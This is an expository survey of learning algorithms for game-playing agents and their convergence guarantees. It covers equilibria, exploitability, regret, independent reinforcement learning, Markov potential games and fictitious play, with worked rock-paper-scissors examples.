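# Learning frameworks for game-playing agents and their convergence guarantees

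## Games, strategies and what convergence means

Learning in games is the study of how an agent can arrive at a good strategy by playing, when the other players may be learning at the same time. It combines game theory, which describes which outcomes are stable among players with different aims, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed. In a game the opponent is part of the environment, and if the opponent learns too, a strategy that used to win can start to lose. Self-play, in which a program trains against current or past copies of itself, has nonetheless produced superhuman programs for two-player poker and for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each side sees only part of the board (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026,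 *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*). The training methods differ in which strategies they reach and how fast, and stating such results precisely requires a few definitions.

### Three ways to write down a game

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. All players choose once, at the same moment. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row:

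| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same number with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for what game theorists call a "strategy". A policy may be deterministic ("always rock") or mixed, meaning that it assigns a probability to each action. If the row player uses the mixture $x$ and the column player the mixture $y$, the row player's expected payoff is $u(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_i A_{ij} y_j$, where $A$ is the table. Against a fixed opponent, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, and much of what follows relies on this.

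The extensive form suits games with several moves and hidden information. It is a tree in which each node is a position, each branch is a move, chance nodes stand for dice or dealt cards, and the leaves give the payoffs. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so many positions look the same to that player. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, and a policy has to use the same action probabilities at every position in the group. Rock-paper-scissors also fits this form if one player moves first and the other player's three positions belong to a single information set.

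Even in Kuhn poker, a standard toy game, the normal form is much larger than the game tree. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king; each player antes one chip and gets one card, and a hand contains at most one bet of one chip. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts six information sets per player. With two actions at each, a player has $2^6=64$ deterministic policies, so the normal form is a 64 × 64 matrix. Algorithms for larger games therefore work on the game tree.

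Most theorems about such trees assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, randomising separately at each information set is as powerful as drawing a whole deterministic policy at random before the game starts. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, calls perfect recall a very important condition for the convergence of exact tabular algorithms, which store separate numbers for every information set. A neural network that sees only the current observation lacks perfect recall, even if the game itself has it.

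In a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, players move through a sequence of states. In each state, which all players observe, they act simultaneously, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A player whose opponents keep their policies fixed also faces a Markov decision process, and its optimal policy there is a best reply to those opponents. If the opponents are learning too, that process changes as their policies change, and naive learners can cycle without converging.

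### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns the most against fixed policies of the other players. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". Because payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, at least one best response is always deterministic, even when the game has no good deterministic policy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by switching. Against a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, replying with rock, paper or scissors earns an average of $s-p$, $r-s$ or $p-r$, respectively. These numbers sum to zero, so at least one is positive unless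 $r=p=s=1/3$. The uniform mixture is therefore the only policy that an opponent can't exploit, and the game's only equilibrium is for both players to use it.

For two-player zero-sum games John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y)=\min_y \max_x u(x,y)=v.$$

On the left side of the equation, the row player commits to a mixture and the column player replies to it; on the right side, the order is reversed. If players could use only deterministic policies in rock-paper-scissors, the left side would be −1 and the right side 1, because whoever commits first loses. When they can mix, both sides equal the same number $v$, called the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

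The theorem makes an equilibrium policy a good strategy in this class of games. Whatever the opponent does, the policy secures an average of at least $v$ in the row seat and at least $-v$ in the column seat. Kuhn poker is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the player who acts first, so an equilibrium player in that seat can lose up to that amount per hand on average. Over equal numbers of hands in each seat, the two values cancel and the equilibrium player cannot lose on average. Equilibria are also interchangeable. If a game has several, one player's policy from one equilibrium and the opponent's policy from another also form an equilibrium, so the players need not agree on which one they are playing. However, an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture earns 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would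 earn 1.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the case for playing a Nash equilibrium is weaker. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. If they go to the same place, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria, but if each player follows a different one, they end up apart and get nothing. Garrido-Merchán computes that the game's mixed equilibrium leaves the pair apart with probability 5/9 and gives each an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 each would get by going to the other's preferred event together. Knowing that players in such a game have reached a Nash equilibrium is therefore little guide to how well they do.

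### Exploitability and NashConv

Learning algorithms stop short of an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of distance. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the full set of policies, $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the current payoffs of the two players cancel, and half of what remains is the exploitability:

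$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')}{2}.$$

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret exploitability as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. They add that in complex games, agents with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. Theoretical papers mostly use NashConv, which they call the duality gap in two-player zero-sum games.

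Suppose the policy for both seats is "always rock". An opponent in the row seat plays paper and earns 1, and an opponent in the column seat plays paper and reduces the row player's payoff to −1. NashConv is $1-(-1)=2$ and exploitability is 1, the largest value the game allows. Every reply to the uniform mixture earns 0 from either seat, so both measures are 0. If the policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is paper, which earns $\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$, so exploitability is 0.25 and NashConv is 0.5.

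### From regret to equilibrium

Regret describes a history of play, whereas exploitability describes a policy. It is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single policy in every round, chosen in hindsight, against the same opponent moves. Suppose a player chose rock 100 times while the opponent chose paper 60 times and rock 40 times. The player lost 60 points. Playing paper every round would have won 40, the most any single policy could have won, so the regret is 100 in total, or 1 per round. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero against every possible sequence of opponent moves.

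The link between the two notions is the central theorem of the subject. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) credits it to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's work of 1999. Let two players in a zero-sum game use policies $x^t$ and $y^t$ in rounds $t=1,\dots,T$. Following the definitions of Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, their regrets are

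$$\mathrm{Reg}_1=\max_x\sum_t u(x,y^t)-\sum_t u(x^t,y^t),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_2=\sum_t u(x^t,y^t)-\min_y\sum_t u(x^t,y).$$

Add the two. The payoffs that the players actually earned cancel. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the policies over the $T$ rounds. Since $u$ is linear in each policy, $\sum_t u(x,y^t)=T\,u(x,\bar y)$, and likewise for the other sum. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_1+\mathrm{Reg}_2}{T}=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\mathrm{NashConv}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

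So NashConv of the average policies is at most the sum of any bounds on the two average regrets, and if both average regrets vanish, the average policies approach equilibrium. No player needs to know the opponent's algorithm or compute an equilibrium. The proof depends on the zero-sum property, because without it the earned payoffs don't cancel. Vanishing regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed policy.

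The theorem also turns a regret bound into a convergence rate. Good algorithms keep total regret within a constant times $\sqrt T$ against any opponent, so the NashConv of the average policy is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Two learners who both use suitable algorithms can improve on this worst-case rate because each faces an opponent whose policy changes smoothly. Their summed regret can stay below a fixed constant for all $T$, which gives a rate of $1/T$. Nguyen and colleagues note that a plain average cannot converge faster than order $1/T$ in the worst case.

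In an extensive-form game, the theorem holds for the average policy of a player who draws one of the past policies at random before each game and follows it to the end, as Rudolph and colleagues describe for fictitious play. Averaging the action probabilities at each information set gives a different policy. Suppose one of two past policies enters every hand and then bets, while the other folds at once but would check if it got further. After the first decision, the correct average always bets because only the betting policy reaches that point, whereas averaging the action probabilities would produce a bet only half the time.

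### Average, best and last iterate

The theorem applies only to average policies, not to the individual policies used in each round. For example, suppose two players both play rock, then both paper, then both scissors, and repeat this cycle. After every third round, both regrets are zero and the average policy is the uniform mixture. Yet each policy they use is deterministic and has exploitability 1.

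The literature therefore uses three notions of convergence. Average-iterate convergence means that the NashConv of $(\bar x,\bar y)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Best-iterate convergence means that the smallest NashConv among the $T$ pairs of policies produced so far goes to zero, and last-iterate convergence means that the NashConv of the most recent pair does. The lockstep players satisfy only the average-iterate condition. Last-iterate convergence implies the other two, but it only brings the policies close to the set of equilibria. In a game with many equilibria, they might drift along that set without settling on one. Nguyen and colleagues treat convergence to a single equilibrium as a separate, stronger property.

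How much this matters depends on how the program stores its policy. A tabular algorithm can keep a running average of its strategies in a second table, but *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that this takes time and memory at every step and that poor early strategies remain in the average.

With neural networks, the average is hard to form because averaging the weights of two networks does not average the functions they compute. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains that a network's hidden units can swap places without changing its output. Two networks with very different weights may therefore represent almost the same function, and the midpoint between them may represent something unrelated. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning,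 Games and Control* (2023) describes average-iterate guarantees as unsatisfactory for large applications for this reason.

Two workarounds are common. A program can save the network from every iteration, or from a random subset, and draw one at the start of each game. *DREAM* (2020) does this. Sampling a network takes little computation, but calculating the average policy's exact probabilities requires evaluating every saved network. Alternatively, the program can train one more network to imitate the average. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) keeps a random sample of information sets and policies from all iterations and fits the extra network to it by least squares. This yields a single compact policy but adds a second source of approximation error. An algorithm with last-iterate convergence needs neither workaround, since the final network is itself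 the policy to deploy. A best-iterate guarantee ensures only that a good policy exists somewhere in the run, and finding it requires measuring the exploitability of the candidates.

### Rates and feedback

A guarantee in the limit means that NashConv goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, and a rate bounds how large it can be after $T$ rounds. The same algorithm can have different guarantees for different iterates. For half-prediction regret matching⁺, a regret-minimising algorithm in which the players update in turn, Nguyen and colleagues prove a rate of $1/T$ for the average and $1/\sqrt T$ for the best iterate. They also prove that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium, but they give no rate for it.

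A convergence guarantee without a rate can be of little practical use. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update, an algorithm that weights each action exponentially in the payoff it would have earned so far, counting the latest round twice. Its last iterate is known to converge. But in a family of games with two actions per player, indexed by a small number $\delta$, some policy pair produced after at least the order of $1/\delta$ rounds still has NashConv above a fixed constant. No single rate of last-iterate convergence therefore holds for all these games. The paper distinguishes uniform rates, which hold for every game of a given size, from universal rates, whose constants may depend on the game and may be enormous. The algorithm's best iterate does have a uniform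 rate, $T^{-1/6}$, in two-action games whose equilibrium uses every action.

Rates also depend on what the learner observes. With exact feedback, a player learns after each round what each of its actions would have earned on average against the opponent's current mixture. Against the half-rock policy above, these values are 0, ¼ and −¼ for rock, paper and scissors. With bandit feedback, the barest form of sampled feedback, the player sees only the result of the action it took. It must estimate each action's average payoff from many noisy rounds, so it has to keep trying even actions that look bad. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves last-iterate rates of $1/T$ with exact feedback and about $T^{-1/5}$ with bandit feedback in two-player zero-sum normal-form games. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound on NashConv to a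 tenth takes 10 times as many rounds with exact feedback and 100,000 times as many with bandit feedback.

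## Independent reinforcement learning: where it converges and where it cycles

The simplest way to train agents for a game is to give each one an ordinary single-agent algorithm and let them play. Each agent adjusts its policy to earn more reward and treats the other players as part of its environment. Researchers call this independent reinforcement learning. An agent needs only its own observations, actions and rewards, and doesn't have to know how many other players there are or whether they are partners or opponents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* that this approach scales linearly with the number of agents, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

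### Why the single-agent proofs fail

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, write out the Markov decision process that a player faces while the others keep their policies fixed. In terms of rewards, a player $i$ who takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ faces

$$r_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$P_i^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

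where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions and $P$ for the game's transition probabilities. Both averages contain the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, so the process stays fixed only while those policies do.

The standard convergence proofs fail when opponents also learn. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state, and its proof shows that these estimates approach a fixed target, but the target moves as the opponent's policy changes. Policy gradient methods shift action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward, and their proofs rely on each small step being an improvement. In a game, a step is an improvement against the opponent's current policy, but the opponent changes that policy at the same time. When two copies of the same learner play rock-paper-scissors, each player's update would raise its expected reward if the other's policy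 stayed fixed, but because both update together, each still has an expected reward of 0 in every round.

Players can cycle even if they know the exact value of every action. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) cites a result that Anne Condon proved in 1990 for games in which only one player moves in each state. In these games, the players can cycle when both repeatedly switch to the best-looking action in each state, and also when both compute full best responses. The process converges if one player uses the switching rule and the other computes a full best response every time.

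### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players use the same policy, with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for rock, paper and scissors, and update simultaneously. As before, the three actions earn $s-p$, $r-s$ and $p-r$. Gradient ascent adds $\eta$ times these values to the probabilities, where $\eta$ is the step size. This step is always at right angles to the line from the current policy to the uniform mixture, so the policy moves around this equilibrium. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step also multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+3\eta^2}$, until the policy reaches the edge of the set of valid probabilities. The distance grows by about 70% per full turn with $\eta=0.1$, and by about 6% with $\eta=0.01$.

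Multiplicative weights update, another common rule, multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the action's value, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The table shows its updates with $\eta=1$, starting from the policy that plays rock half the time.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
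| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.157 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.605 | 0.261 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.709 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.449 | 0.032 | 0.519 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.80 |

The players drift from rock to paper, then to scissors, and after 14 updates back to rock. They now favour rock much more strongly than at the start, and their policy is three times as exploitable. The average of their first 14 policies has an exploitability of only 0.09.

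### Recurrence, and what a finite step adds

The spiral comes from the size of the steps. With infinitely small steps, the policies would travel around closed curves. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of this for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a score $y_i$ for its actions, the total payoff that each would have earned so far, and plays

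$$x_i=\arg\max_{x}\{\langle y_i,x\rangle-h_i(x)\}.$$

The regulariser $h_i$ is a convex penalty that keeps the player from always putting all its probability on the action that has done best so far. A negative entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a squared-distance penalty gives a form of gradient play.

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof has three steps:

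1. The rate at which a player's scores change depends only on the opponent's policy. It follows that the flow of score differences preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point.
2. If $x^*$ is the equilibrium and $h_i^*$ the convex conjugate of the regulariser, the quantity $G=\sum_i[h_i^*(y_i)-\langle y_i,x_i^*\rangle]$ never changes, because the game is zero-sum. This keeps the score differences bounded.
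3. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that a volume-preserving flow with bounded paths keeps returning to its starting region.

For the two identical players in the example, if $G$ is constant, so is the product $r\cdot p\cdot s$. This product is largest at the uniform mixture, so a path that starts elsewhere can never reach that mixture.

The result holds whichever regulariser each player uses. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that a player's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the opponent does. The average policies therefore approach equilibrium quickly, while the actual policies cycle forever. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and then cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single, deterministic equilibrium.

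A finite step turns the closed curves into an outward spiral. In the example, each multiplicative weights update divides $r\cdot p\cdot s$ by $Z^3$, where $Z=\sum_i x_i e^{\eta v_i}$ is the rescaling factor. The exponential function is convex and the policy's average payoff against itself is 0, so $Z$ exceeds 1 unless the policy is uniform. The product therefore falls at every update, whatever the step size, and tends to zero. Over the 14 updates in the table it falls from 0.031 to 0.004. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. The regulariser in these algorithms only smooths the choice of policy. Stopping the cycle takes a different kind of regularisation, which changes the payoffs.

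### Policies that work only with familiar partners

Independent learners can also settle on policies that depend too heavily on the agents they trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using simple first-person grid worlds. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent that hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point and sends its target to a new starting place. In a gathering game, agents earn points by collecting apples. In a pathfinding game, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

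The researchers repeated each training run several times, changing only the random seed. Run $d$ produced a pair of policies, one for each player. They then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, played 100 episodes per pairing, and entered the average total reward of the two players in a square table, the joint-policy correlation matrix. The diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other entries hold the scores of strangers. With $\bar D$ as the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ as the mean of the rest, the average proportional loss is

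$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

On the smallest laser-tag map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44, while agents that had not trained together scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The last column of the table below gives the loss for a population method, which trains each new policy against a mixture of other policies.

| Game and map | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss with population method |
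|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | below 0 |

The two losses that Lanctot and colleagues report for small3 don't match their mean scores, which imply 60.7% for independent learners and 13.1% for the population method. With either set of figures, the loss grows with the size of the map, as the agents see a smaller part of it. On small2 they see almost everything, so hidden information cannot fully explain the loss. The researchers presume that gathering and pathfinding did not have this problem because the agents there have little need to coordinate.

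These strangers had learned with the same algorithm on the same map, so the experiment is a mild test of generalisation. The score adds both players' rewards, so a drop in score means that the pair made fewer tags in total. The experiment does not measure exploitability, and a small drop would not show that either agent could withstand an opponent trained to beat it.

### Markov potential games

Independent learning does converge when a single function tracks every player's incentives. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a Markov game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ such that, for every player $i$, starting state $s$ and pair of policies $\pi_i,\pi_i'$,

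$$\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V^i_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

Here $V^i_s$ is player $i$'s expected long-run reward from state $s$. When only player $i$ changes policy, the potential $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as $V^i_s$. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward.

Traffic is another example, and *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with several stages. Suppose that a road with $k$ drivers costs each of them $c(k)$, and let its contribution to the potential be $c(1)+c(2)+\dots+c(k)$. If a driver moves from road A, which has three drivers, to road B, which has one, that driver's cost changes by $c_B(2)-c_A(3)$. The potential changes by the same amount, because it loses the term $c_A(3)$ and gains $c_B(2)$. Drivers seek to reduce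 their costs, so they lower the potential, whereas players who seek rewards raise it.

Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. If play starts with rock against scissors and the loser of each round switches to the winning reply, the players are back where they started after six switches. Each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 2 points, so a potential would have to rise by 12 and yet return to its original value.

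The convergence proof depends on each player's reward being equal to $\Phi$ plus a term that the player's own policy does not affect, so the reward and $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to that policy. When all players take a policy gradient step at once, without communicating, their combined update is one ordinary gradient step on $\Phi$. With a small enough step size, $\Phi$ rises until its gradient is nearly zero. If the starting distribution gives every state some probability, a player facing fixed opponents who cannot gain from any small change of policy cannot gain from a large one either. A point where the gradient is nearly zero is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium.

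Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents with exact gradients reach a policy from which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy within on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. If the agents estimate gradients from their own play and explore at random, the bound is of order $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 64. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) keep the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate but remove its explicit dependence on the number of states. They also prove a sample bound of order $1/\epsilon^5$ for linear function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a weighted sum of features.

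Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that small action probabilities can still change quickly. In terms of action probabilities, it is the same rule as multiplicative weights, which spirals outwards in rock-paper-scissors. Fox and colleagues prove that in Markov potential games, the last iterate of natural policy gradient converges to equilibrium for a small enough constant step size. This limit matters even in these games, because earlier work found chaotic behaviour with large steps. On a simple road network, for example, all drivers might rush to the emptier road at once. Sun and colleagues improve the rate to $1/\epsilon$, but only for the average gap over the run. Their result also requires exact values and holds only after an initial period of unspecified length. Their bound contains a factor that can be extremely large if the policies give the best actions almost no probability.

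These results don't guarantee a good equilibrium, since different starting points can lead to equilibria with different rewards, as in the battle of the sexes. It can also be hard to tell whether a game belongs to the class. Leonardos and colleagues construct Markov games in which each state taken separately has a potential but the whole game does not, because actions also affect which state comes next. Without a potential or some other special structure, even a coarse correlated equilibrium can be computationally hard for independent learners to find.

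### Two-player zero-sum Markov games

The averaging argument also fails in zero-sum Markov games, because a policy affects which states the players reach and the expected payoff is therefore no longer linear in the action probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the players unequal learning rates. The fast player adapts so quickly that it stays close to a best response. The slow player therefore faces a nearly worst-case opponent at every step and learns to do well against it, much as in Condon's convergent case.

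Each player observes the state, its own action and the reward, but not the opponent's action. For a target error $\epsilon$, the slow player's step size is of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's of order $\epsilon^{6}$. Ignoring constants, at $\epsilon=0.1$ the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the size of the game, $1/\epsilon$ and a measure of how hard some states are to reach.

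The guarantee covers only the slow player and holds only on average. A policy drawn at random from that player's training run has an expected worst-case loss within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. A second run with the roles reversed gives a policy for the other player. The players must also agree in advance which of them will be slow, so the method is not fully independent. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether players with equal learning rates could achieve last-iterate convergence.

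Later algorithms do so by changing the update rule. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the fastest rate so far. After $t$ rounds, the NashConv of the current policies is at most of order $t^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound of this kind, from 2023, was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Cutting the bound to a tenth now takes 10,000 times as many rounds, down from more than a billion times as many.

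Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own payoffs, and knows the discount factor and how many actions each side has. The algorithm treats every state as a matrix game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate of future rewards. It holds those estimates fixed until play has visited every state at least once, then changes them by a limited amount. This gives the policies time to adapt before the estimates change again, which addresses the non-stationarity that makes simpler learners fail.

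Zhang has to assume that play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever fixed policies the players use. Most board games fail this condition, because if neither player chooses an opening, the positions that follow it never arise.

Players who share more information can converge faster, as in two methods that compute equilibria efficiently but are not independent learning. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) presents a method that reduces the error by a constant factor per iteration, but each iteration evaluates both policies together and solves a joint matrix game in every state. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) presents a method that reaches an error of $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon$ iterations in a class of games built from pairwise interactions, but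 every player must know the rewards and transition probabilities and see everyone's current policy.

All four guarantees are for learners that store a separate table entry for each state. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends independent learning at two speeds to approximated value functions and relates the method to DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. According to the paper, most earlier methods with function approximation either treated the two players differently or required them to coordinate. The Markov game model also lets both players see the whole state, so these theorems do not apply to poker, where each player's cards are hidden from the other.

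## Fictitious play

Independent learners react to what their opponents are doing now. In fictitious play, the oldest learning rule for games, each player reacts to the opponent's whole history instead. George Brown, who published the rule in 1951, imagined players simulating the game in their heads, which explains the name. In every round, each player works out how often the opponent has used each action so far, treats those frequencies as a fixed mixed policy, and plays a best response to it:

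$$x^{t+1}\in\arg\max_x u(x,\bar y^t),\qquad y^{t+1}\in\arg\min_y u(\bar x^t,y).$$

Here $\bar x^t$ and $\bar y^t$ are the averages of the first $t$ moves. The first moves are arbitrary, and a tie-breaking rule decides between equally good actions. A player needs to track only one running score per action, the total that the action would have earned against the opponent's past moves. Fictitious play is therefore follow-the-regularised-leader without the regulariser.

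### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their moves then match each other in every round. The counts and scores below follow the same order.

| Round | Both play | Counts so far | Scores | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
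| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |

The players cycle forever, choosing rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. Each move on its own has exploitability 1, but the players' average strategies converge. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this sequence. After $9k^2$ rounds, the players have chosen rock $3k^2-2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2+2k$ times, and the highest total score of any move against those counts is $2k$. After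 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320. The players will choose rock for the next 61 rounds, but their average strategy has an exploitability of only 0.022.

In this game, the exploitability of the average strategy equals the highest score divided by the number of rounds. An action draws against itself, so the leading action's score does not change while the action that beats it gains a point per round. The larger the gap between their scores, the longer it takes to close. The highest score therefore grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of runs. Exploitability falls as $1/\sqrt t$, so its value at round 900 is a tenth of its value at round 9.

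### Robinson's theorem

Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm. An opponent who knows the rule and how it breaks ties can predict every move and win every round, and the player's regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A convergence proof must therefore use the fact that both players follow the rule. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game, the NashConv of the players' average strategies goes to zero, whatever their first moves and however they break ties.

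Her proof works by induction, removing one row or column of the payoff table at a time. For a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it implies a convergence rate of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. This gives $t^{-1/2}$ when each player has two actions, but only $t^{-1/4}$ for rock-paper-scissors, where the actual rate is $t^{-1/2}$. For the 64 × 64 normal form of Kuhn poker, the exponent is 1/126, so reducing the bound to a tenth would take $10^{126}$ times as many rounds.

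The theorem promises only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that they may wander within it forever. In one of Moon's examples the row player has two actions and the column player three:

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

Any mixture that plays top between a quarter and three quarters of the time is an equilibrium policy for the row player. Once the row player's average is inside this range, the column player's best response is the safe action, which gives the row player the same payoff for either row. The ranking of the row player's scores then stays the same, so the row player repeats the same action until its average leaves the range on the other side. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this movement if a player starts without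 prior beliefs and its equilibrium policies fill a region of positive size and all use every action.

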